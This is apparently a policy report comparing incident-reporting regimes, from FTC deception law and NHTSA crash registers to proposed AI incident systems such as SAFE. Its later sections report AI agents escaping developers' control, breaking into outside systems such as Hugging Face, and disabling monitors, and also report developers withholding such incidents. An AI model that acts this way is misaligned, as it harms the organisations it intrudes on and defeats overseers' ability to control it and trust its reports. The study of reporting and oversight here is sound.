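The FTC can act against a company for deception if its statement is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. CNA notes that this power could apply to an AI company that hides known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The FTC's power isn't limited to catastrophic risk, unlike SB 53's ban on false statements.

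If an AI developer advertised that it monitored every agent but had switched the monitor off for nine months, the case would closely resemble the FTC's first case against Uber. The agency would need the developer's logs and a reason to request them. An incident report or an employee could provide that reason. The agency would not need to show that an agent had escaped while the monitor was off.

The penalties for a first offence are usually weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Uber, for example, paid the FTC nothing in 2018. The SEC can seek fines straight away, but it has to show that the statement mattered to investors. Its decision to drop the SolarWinds case shows that enforcement can depend on an agency's priorities as well as the evidence.

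Deception law may also encourage companies to say less. After the SolarWinds ruling, a cautious lawyer would tell a company to replace "we require strong passwords on every system" with "we take security seriously", which is too vague for any document to disprove. AI developers have the same incentive. SB 53 partly counters it by making large developers publish frameworks, but a developer can still describe its safeguards so generally that a regulator would struggle to find an incident that contradicts the description.

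## Automated driving: crash registers used to test developers' safety figures

Developers of self-driving cars must report individual crashes to the US government, which publishes the reports with the companies' names. Outsiders can therefore check the number of crashes behind a claimed crash rate, but they usually have to rely on the company for the number of miles driven.

### The federal crash register

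The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires certain companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The Order covers automated driving systems, such as a robotaxi's, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays responsible.

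NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires companies to report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If an automated driving system was in use, the five-day deadline also applies when any vehicle was towed. Companies report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

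These triggers leave much less to the company's judgement than California's SB 53 does, because whether an airbag went off is a matter of fact. Companies also have to report alleged crashes they have not yet verified.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* puts the number of reporting companies at 106. The agency expects about 5,400 first reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on driver assistance. The public files include the company, the vehicle model, the month, the object struck and a written narrative.

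The 2025 amendment removed some useful information. Companies no longer have to report a crash if another vehicle hit theirs and did no more than $1,000 of damage, unless it meets one of the serious criteria. Human drivers often bump into stationary robotaxis, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the cars had become safer. A passenger's sore neck after such a bump can also go unreported if nobody went to hospital. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have had no crashes, so a company can now hide a crash without making a false statement.

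NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency responded to comments on renewing the Order and declined to add mileage, near misses or independent verification to it. It said the Order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could demand mileage during an investigation. The agency plans to turn the Order into a permanent regulation, which may give critics another chance to seek these additions.

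Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the duty to report begins only when a company receives notice of a crash. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise driver-assistance system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Ford's cars sent data back to the company, but Ford had not designed its data system to transmit information about crashes. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. Even with those sources, a company that collects less data will learn of fewer crashes.

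### California's mileage and disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, and it publishes the reports. It has also collected their test mileage, so outsiders could calculate crash rates. For example, *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 crashes for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, in 4.1 million test miles from 2015 to 2019, or about 15 per million miles.

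Companies also had to report every disengagement during tests with a safety driver. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over for safety reasons or the system gives up control because of a failure. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The ranking was unreliable, mainly because companies counted disengagements differently. Apple's official figure for 2018 was one disengagement every 1.1 miles, among the worst in the state. But during that year Apple started counting only "important" disengagements, such as those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. By that measure, its cars drove about 2,000 miles between disengagements. The change in counting almost certainly explains most of that increase.

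Disengagement counts could also be too small to support a ranking. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported 18,050 miles per disengagement, compared with 13,219 for Waymo. Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, so its true figure could plausibly have been from 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Waymo's figure was based on 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles.

A company could improve its disengagement figure by testing on easier roads or, more dangerously, by telling its safety drivers to intervene later. Disengagement reports also cannot measure the safety of a robotaxi service with no driver on board to take over.

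Waymo tried a more informative method in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), simulating what would have happened if its safety drivers had not intervened. In 6.1 million miles, its cars had 18 actual collisions or other contacts, and the simulations added 29. The simulations separate harmless disengagements from dangerous ones, but outsiders cannot rerun them to check the result.

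The rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking is a crude sign of a near miss, and federal reports leave it out. The rules do not change the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out. Outsiders will benefit from the new data only if the state publishes them by company.

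### Building and checking a crash rate

To claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, a company divides the number of crashes its cars have had by the miles they have driven, then compares that rate with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark has to match the cars' driving in several ways.

A fair comparison has to account for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in one city and two in another. If a company does three-quarters of its driving in the first city, the right benchmark is the weighted average, 3.5. If the company's own rate is 1.75, its cars have half as many injury crashes as human drivers would. Compared with the human rate in the safer city alone, the company's rate would be only 12.5% lower.

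Crash rates are also comparable only if they cover crashes of similar severity. Waymo's test cars had 15 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones that a human driver might never report. The human benchmark in one of Waymo's later studies, 4.68 crashes per million miles, counted only police-reported crashes. Comparing the two rates directly would wrongly suggest that the test cars were about three times as dangerous as human drivers.

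The correction for unreported human crashes also affects the result. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, the correction raises the benchmark by half. A company with 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark would have only 70% fewer than the uncorrected one.

Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano have published two such comparisons in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention. The first covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison of crash types, summarises the first study's results as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. At the benchmark rate of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance, compared with about four for Waymo's cars. If the benchmark is exact, a count of four is consistent with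 a true reduction of about 49% to 95%.

The second comparison covered 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025 and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these with a reported injury than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Waymo's crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers for any of the 11 types.

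Waymo updates the comparison on its website and lets anyone download the data. By June 2025 the comparison covered 96 million miles and showed 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 80% fewer with any injury. That distance is still too short to establish a rate for fatal crashes alone.

The table shows who supplies each part of the calculation.

| Input | Source | What outsiders can check |
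|---|---|---|
| Crashes | The company's reports to NHTSA | Individual entries, against police records, news reports and lawsuits |
| Severity | The same reports | Deaths and hospital visits fairly easily; minor injuries less so |
| Miles | The company | Filings with California's regulators; elsewhere, little more than whether the total is plausible |
| Where the cars drove | The company | The service area, but not the exact mix of streets |
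| Human crash rate | Police and traffic data | Most of it, though the correction for unreported crashes is an estimate |

The unverifiable inputs matter less when the claimed difference is large. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by a quarter, an 80% reduction would shrink to 75%. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had claimed five times its real mileage or left four-fifths of its injury crashes out of the register. Either would be hard to hide in cities where injured people hire lawyers and anyone can see the cars. But a company that was no safer than its benchmark could appear 10% safer by overstating its mileage by about 11%.

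Outsiders have also found ways to use some data that doesn't come from the company. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims by other people instead of Waymo's crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance. The people making the claims had a strong incentive to come forward. But Waymo still supplied the mileage figure, and its staff helped write the study.

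*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in the federal register with the mix among human drivers, so it does not need mileage figures. If a company doubled its claimed mileage, every crash rate would halve, but each type's share of the crashes would stay the same. A type that automated driving reduces more than the others should make up a smaller share than it does among human drivers. The results agree with Waymo's about intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and a much higher crash rate.

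Where regulators collect mileage, outsiders can calculate crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with mileage that companies had filed with California's regulators. It used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the human benchmark, which is a closer match for a robotaxi than the average motorist. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a higher driverless crash rate than Waymo, but the comparison covered only about one million driverless miles for Waymo and about 750,000 for Cruise.

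### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told journalists that its car had "braked aggressively" and did not mention the dragging. Its first reports to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

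On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The company later paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a month after the criminal settlement.

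Cruise had reported the crash, so a researcher calculating its crash rate would have counted it correctly. But the report left out that the car dragged the person after the first impact. That was the most important fact about the car's safety, because a human driver would probably not have driven off with someone still underneath. Dozens of people could confirm the crash, but the clearest evidence of the dragging was Cruise's own video. Officials could discover the omission because they could demand the video and compare what Cruise had told different agencies.

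### Tesla's redacted narratives

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. The agency withholds them until its chief counsel decides whether the request is justified, so a company can hide the narrative immediately and may never have to justify doing so. NHTSA warns companies in the Order that it will not keep the rest of the form confidential, which may weaken any claim to secrecy under the Supreme Court's food-stamp decision.

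Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla had redacted the narrative of every crash, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reports that no other operator of automated driving systems did this. Tesla argued that competitors could use the redacted information to judge its progress.

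By May 2026 Tesla had withdrawn the redactions, making its accounts of 17 crashes public. In seven, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or barely moving. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. The other two involved a dog and a car reversing the wrong way. Electrek, which had criticised Tesla's secrecy, concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. That seems fair, although Tesla wrote all the accounts.

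In two of the eight collisions with stationary objects, a remote operator was driving. The car had got stuck, and an employee took control and drove it into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Apart from the narrative, the form showed that a Tesla had hit a fixed object at 8 mph but not who was driving, so a reader would naturally have blamed the software. The narratives show that the software did not cause those two crashes, but they are also evidence against any claim that remote operators make the service safe.

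Tesla still redacts its reports on driver-assistance crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and blacked out 99.9% of the narratives. Its large share may simply reflect how many Teslas have these systems and how well the company can detect crashes.

Electrek has recovered some of the missing information by matching the unredacted details, such as the city, month, time and speed, with local news. By October 2026 it had linked nine fatal crashes to reports in which Tesla stated that driver assistance was in use, which the local coverage had not mentioned. Electrek had also noticed from news reports that a fatal crash in New Jersey seemed to be missing from the register, and the crash appeared in the next release. The matches show that Tesla redacts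 information relevant to explaining why people died. They do not prove that the system caused the crashes, because the reports cover any use in the 30 seconds before the crash and the driver may have overridden it.

Crash reports may also reach the register late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, states that the company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The agency opened an audit to find out whether the company had broken the Order.

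These gaps matter because Tesla publishes its own favourable crash rates. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's data. An outsider would need Tesla's mileage on each type of road to recalculate the rates, and the crash narratives to judge which crashes to count.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. Austin's school district has cameras on its buses that record drivers who fail to stop. In November 2025 the district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of those came after Waymo said it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until it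 could guarantee that the cars would stop for buses.

Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December for a software fix that it could make remotely. The cameras recorded more violations after the recall, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Waymo pointed out that none of its cars had hit anyone.

None of the violations involved a collision, so none belonged in the federal crash register. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could be entirely accurate and still not reflect these violations. The district's records cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because they do not show how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and behaved correctly. But refuting Waymo's claim that it had solved the problem did not require a failure rate, only a single violation by an updated car. Waymo could still have argued that some of the cars had not yet received the update, and only its own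 logs could settle that.

Crash registers also omit other dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. *Green Lights And Red Flags* (Mondaq, 2026) describes how NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. California police can now cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026). Those citations could become another record of failures that does not depend on company reporting.

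### What carries over to AI agents

Miles are a good measure of exposure because every car records them and governments already estimate how often human drivers crash per mile. AI developers have no comparable unit. One agent run might last a few seconds and another several days, with access to hundreds of computers. Developers also lack an established human benchmark, since nobody keeps a national count of how often employees exceed their instructions.

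Some features of the Order would be easier for AI laws to copy. The laws could use objective triggers comparable to airbag deployment, such as an agent connecting to a system outside an approved list or using a password nobody gave it. They could require a report as soon as someone alleges such an event, before the developer has decided whether it was serious. Tesla's reports suggest that the form should also include whether a person or the AI was in control, in a field the company cannot redact.

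Outside evidence is harder to get for AI agents than for cars. Other drivers, bus cameras, police officers and insurers all produce evidence about a car without its maker's permission. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may leave traces there, although the victim might not know whose agent it was. If an agent disables a monitor inside its developer's network, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs.

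Ford's experience suggests that a manufacturer that sells cars to the public may not hear of a crash until weeks later, whereas a robotaxi company runs its own fleet and usually knows at once. NHTSA's Order handles this poorly for privately owned cars because it doesn't require their owners to report crashes. An AI law that applied only to developers would have the same gap, since many businesses run AI agents on their own computers using a developer's model and may be the only ones able to report a failure.

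## Publication or confidentiality: natural experiments and comparative studies

Nuclear plants, airlines and car makers differ in so many ways that comparing their records cannot isolate the effect of publication. Natural experiments come closer. Researchers compare places or periods with and without a rule they did not impose themselves, such as states that passed the same law in different years.

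Publishing incident records might make operators behave more safely, but it might also make them report less. If the effect on reporting is strong, publishing a register could gradually empty it. There is much better evidence about the effect on safety than about the effect on reporting.

### Does publication change conduct?

American mines provide an unusually clean test of how publicity affects safety. Mine safety records were already public when the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required only owners registered with the SEC to repeat them in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared those owners' mines with other mines. In a 2016 working paper, they estimated that the rule reduced citations for violations by 11% and injuries by 13%.

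The records were already public, so the rule presumably worked by drawing attention to them. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, stock-market reactions and mutual funds' holdings support that explanation. Labour productivity also fell, as one would expect if mines spent more time on safety.

The main weakness is that SEC-registered companies may differ from other mine owners in ways that affected their safety at the time. For example, an explosion at a listed company's mine in West Virginia killed 29 people three months before the law passed, which may have put particular pressure on other listed companies. Mines also report their own injuries, so under-reporting could explain some of the 13% fall, but citations, which inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount.

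Press releases may have an even larger effect. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, began issuing them about employers it had penalised. The threshold was a fine of at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. Employers fined just below and just above that amount are probably similar, except that only those above it get a press release.

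Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to study other workplaces and found that they complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries after a press release about one of their peers. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared costly reactions from their workers. The effect may therefore be weaker where unions and local newspapers have declined, as the American Economic Association notes in its summary of the study.

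OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, a problem Johnson analyses in an appendix. If a press release prompted workers at nearby companies to complain, inspectors might visit a different mix of workplaces. They could then find more or fewer violations even if no employer had changed its conduct.

A more important limitation for incident reporting is that OSHA publicised what its own inspectors had found, so an employer could not avoid the publicity by staying silent. Johnson's result is a good argument for publishing regulators' findings about AI developers, but a weaker one for publishing the reports developers file about themselves, because they can respond by filing fewer.

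### Breach laws and hospital report cards

Data breach laws do depend on companies reporting themselves. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compares American states before and after they required companies to tell people about stolen data, and estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1%. An earlier draft estimated a 5.7% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

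The researchers counted complaints of identity theft to the FTC instead of breaches, because a disclosure law brings previously hidden breaches into the statistics and so makes breaches seem to increase. Complaints have a similar problem, since publicity about a new law might prompt more victims to complain. The researchers tried to correct for this by counting mentions of identity theft in local newspapers, and the result held.

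The researchers describe the 6.1% as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but the complaints covered identity theft from every source. If breaches caused 35% of it, the highest share the researchers cite, those thefts would have had to fall by about 17% to reduce the total by 6.1%. That seems a large effect for laws that work partly through letters to customers. In one survey the researchers mention, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored such letters.

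Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that companies improved their security. The effect may have come from customers who froze their credit or closed accounts after receiving a letter. In the draft, the effect was clearest about a year after a law began and was no longer statistically significant at 18 months. The draft suggests that people may briefly have taken more care and then grown used to the warnings.

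Companies are supposed to improve their security because they fear losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, looked for such a loss at the American hardware chain Home Depot, which disclosed in 2014 that hackers had stolen 56 million card numbers. They reasoned that angry customers could more easily leave a store with a competitor nearby, so they compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, with 114 that were farther away, over 20 weeks. They found no difference in sales after the disclosure and concluded that laws requiring companies to disclose breaches may be ineffective.

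The sales figures are too imprecise to support that conclusion. They are consistent with anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 19%. The figures for customer visits are more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. But the comparison would miss any loss that affected both groups of stores equally. Companies may also improve security because they fear lawsuits.

The details of a breach law may matter more than whether a state has one. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by Aniket Kesari of New York University, who compared provisions of these laws. Requiring companies only to tell customers had little effect on reported identity theft. Requiring them to notify a state regulator as well reduced it by about 10%, while laws that covered even low-risk breaches increased it by 4%.

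The 10% could be due to the regulator, the publicity or both, because some states publish the notices they receive. It is therefore not clear evidence that confidential reporting to a regulator works better than publication. States that require companies to notify a regulator may also enforce their laws more strictly in general.

Publication can also change conduct for the worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere and found that doctors and hospitals became more likely to avoid the sickest patients, whose deaths would have raised their published rates. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially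 for sicker patients. The study covered only two states and the first years of publication, so the long-run effects could differ.

The published death rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but the adjustment left out some of what doctors knew about their patients. AI developers would have the same advantage. If a regulator published how often each developer's agents escaped during tests, a developer could improve its figure by dropping the hardest tests, and perhaps nobody outside the company would notice.

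### Does publication suppress reporting?

Denmark is the usual example of confidentiality increasing reporting. Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes once risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom-of-information law. In 2001 Denmark made the reports confidential and promised not to punish people for most of what they disclosed. It also made it an offence not to report. Controllers had filed about 15 reports a year before the change, and they filed more than 900 in the first year after it.

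Controllers must have left most events unreported before the law changed, since Danish airspace can hardly have become 60 times more dangerous in a year. But the law changed three things at once, and there was no comparison group. Controllers may have filed more reports because journalists could no longer read them, because they no longer feared punishment for their mistakes, or because they could now be punished for not reporting. The increase therefore does not show how many reports Denmark would have received if it had made the other two changes and kept the reports public.

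The increase in reports also does not show that flying became safer. Suppose there were 1,000 reportable events in the year before a reform and controllers reported 15 of them. If there were 1,200 the next year and they reported 900, reports would have increased 60-fold while safety got worse. To detect this, officials would need a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the radar data that investigators used after the Washington collision. More reports do give officials more to learn from, whether or not safety improves.

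The Danish reform let officials compare the air traffic service's safety assurances with many more events than before, but journalists could no longer make that comparison.

None of the studies described here compared regions with the same reporting duty and penalties where only some published the reports. Such a comparison would better isolate the effect of publication. Evidence from the industries in earlier sections suggests that publication discourages reporting least when incidents are hard to conceal, such as an emergency shutdown at a nuclear plant. An AI agent's escape from a test is usually much easier to hide, so publication might discourage more reports.

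The evidence on AI itself consists mostly of testimony from people who want protection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that outside researchers lack legal protection when they test AI systems. Many therefore do not report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several developers' systems share the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, wants to keep the routine exchange of safety information separate from incident reporting. Its argument that companies will share less if they fear exposure is plausible, but its members would also benefit from the secrecy.

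### What comparative studies add

Policy researchers have compared reporting systems across industries to work out how AI incident reporting should be designed. Wei and Heim examined systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They classified them along seven dimensions:

- the goal, which is either learning or accountability;
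- who submits reports and who receives them;
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or people's rights;
- how close an event has to come to causing harm;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who learns the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report.

Compulsory reports usually go to a regulator, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run voluntary systems designed for learning. Wei and Heim explain that people may trust such an agency more because it cannot punish them. They also found that few systems serve both learning and accountability.

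These patterns don't prove that the common choices work best. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so they would probably have left out an industry where a similar system had failed. They also did not compare accident rates under different designs.

Dixon and Frase drew on health care, transport and cybersecurity to propose three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people and organisations could report voluntarily, and members of the public, including journalists, could report through a separate channel. All three would use the same basic format so that analysts could combine the reports, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

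They argue that relying on voluntary reports left gaps in American data on medical errors. But compulsory reporting left gaps too. Colorado received only 17 reports in two years. A duty to report presumably helps only if someone enforces it, and we cannot tell from a description of the rules how much enforcement is needed.

Advocates sometimes claim more than this. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, calls reporting "a proven safety mechanism". The summary mentions the use of reporting in aviation and medicine but cites no measured effect. Aviation became much safer after it adopted incident reporting, but aircraft, training and navigation equipment also improved. Shaffer Shane's first practical proposal, that the British government report incidents in its own use of AI, could at least produce some evidence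 on whether reporting helps.

### Safe harbours

Denmark introduced a safe harbour and confidentiality together, but a legislature could adopt either one alone. For example, a law could waive the fine for a developer that reports an escape within three days, and still require the report to be published with the developer's name.

The scope of a safe harbour determines how much it weakens a regulator. The narrowest kind reduces the penalty for the incident but lets officials use the report as evidence of anything else, including a false safety claim. A second kind keeps the report itself out of enforcement cases but lets officials prove the same facts in other ways. CIRCIA, the American law on cyber incidents, generally takes this approach. The broadest kind gives the company immunity for the event, however officials learn of it. A company with that protection could report an escape that contradicted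 its advertising and avoid liability for that advertising.

A check on safety claims is compatible with the first kind and can also work under the second if officials have access to the company's logs. None of the natural experiments shows whether the narrowest kind would be enough to make companies candid. That kind would still let customers sue over an incident they read about, so a company might prefer to say nothing.

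### Public reports for serious events, protected reports for near misses

Many proposals combine mandatory public reporting of serious events, protected reporting of near misses, and independent investigation. The Institute of Medicine recommended the first two for hospitals, and Dixon and Frase's plan adds an investigating agency. Wei and Heim similarly suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

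One objection is that companies will put everything in the protected channel. If an agent reads a customer's files but copies nothing, its developer can call this a near miss and keep it from the public. Manufacturers sent most reports of surgical stapler malfunctions to the FDA's hidden database, and they did not have to stretch the rules because the FDA allowed it.

Objective triggers like those for car crashes would reduce disputes over which incidents are serious. An AI law could treat any unauthorised entry into an outside system as serious, whether or not it did damage. The law could also require both a public and a protected report on the same event, as the American nuclear industry does for many mishaps.

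Officials could also audit the protected reports. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents and 90 near misses in a year, and files six of the serious incidents as near misses, so that the protected channel contains 96 reports. An auditor who read ten of them at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one of the six, and one who read 30 would have about a 90% chance. This works only if the reports are accurate enough for the auditor to recognise a serious incident, and if the developer loses its protection when it misfiles one.

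An audit of reports cannot find an incident that the developer never filed. Dixon and Frase suggest collecting some data automatically, which would leave less to the company's discretion. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running AI models and found that 15 could build on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari warns that this assumes the company running the model cooperates, which a check on that company cannot rely on.

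### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a largely confidential reporting system for AI, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors to the first draft. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had formed a week before the proposal and already had more than 120 members.

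Members would have to report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it should not. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that believing an environment was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". The rule would therefore cover Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents, which California's law probably would not.

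Wei and Heim's seven dimensions show how different the two systems are.

| Dimension | California's SB 53 | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Frontier developers and the public, to a state agency | Members, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Mainly security |
| Closeness to harm | Most categories require actual harm | Unauthorised access is enough, and some near misses count |
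| Compulsion | Legal duty for developers | Voluntary membership |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The agency | The exchange; others if the member publishes a report |
| What follows | Anonymised annual summary; possible enforcement | Shared recommendations; a public report in some cases |

Members would send the exchange a confidential report within four business days and publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", according to Axios. An update on repairs would follow within 90 days. Members would notify customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The 30-day report could be a check on safety claims, because outsiders could compare it with the company's earlier statements. But the draft allows exceptions for security, legal and investigative reasons, and a company facing a lawsuit could probably claim one.

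The draft also requires members to preserve evidence such as an agent's instructions, its actions and the passwords it used. Nvidia executive Justin Boitano told Axios that the software surrounding an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, could serve as its flight recorder. A plane's flight recorder is useful partly because investigators can demand it after a crash, whereas SAFE could not force a company to hand over its logs.

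SAFE offers no formal safe harbour either. A member that disclosed an incident could be sued over it, while a company that stayed out would risk nothing under the scheme. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and another Nvidia executive said there had been "very little pushback". However, cybersecurity companies mostly share information about attackers, and it is considerably more awkward for a company to share evidence that its own product attacked somebody.

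SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's reporting system for pilots, but no public body would run it, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". In his CircleID article, Accascina objected that a company should not alone decide whether a report about its own failure is safe to publish. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer if developers kept quiet, he replied that it would at least provide a common record where none existed.

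OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The developers whose agents had caused the summer's best-known incidents would therefore not have been committed to reporting to SAFE. But Hugging Face, one of the victims, was a member. If SAFE accepts reports from victims, it could receive evidence about developers that never agreed to provide any.

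## Frontier AI incidents of 2026: which claims were checked, and by whom

AI agents repeatedly escaped their developers' control in 2026, but the public did not learn of any of these incidents from a government register. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, attributes what was publicly known to independent research and to disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, and government evaluators. A lawsuit by California's attorney general made more information public in November.

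### Who revealed each incident

OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In early September Reuters also reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

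Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. By September Meta had disclosed similar intrusions by its own systems, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hoefer gives the dates for Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip. In the table, a dash marks a date missing from these accounts.

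| Incident | When it happened | When the developer detected it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July, then 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | – | – | Early September | Reuters |
| OpenAI models obtain non-public data from Australian government websites (alleged) | June | – | – | By 16 November | Included in California's lawsuit |
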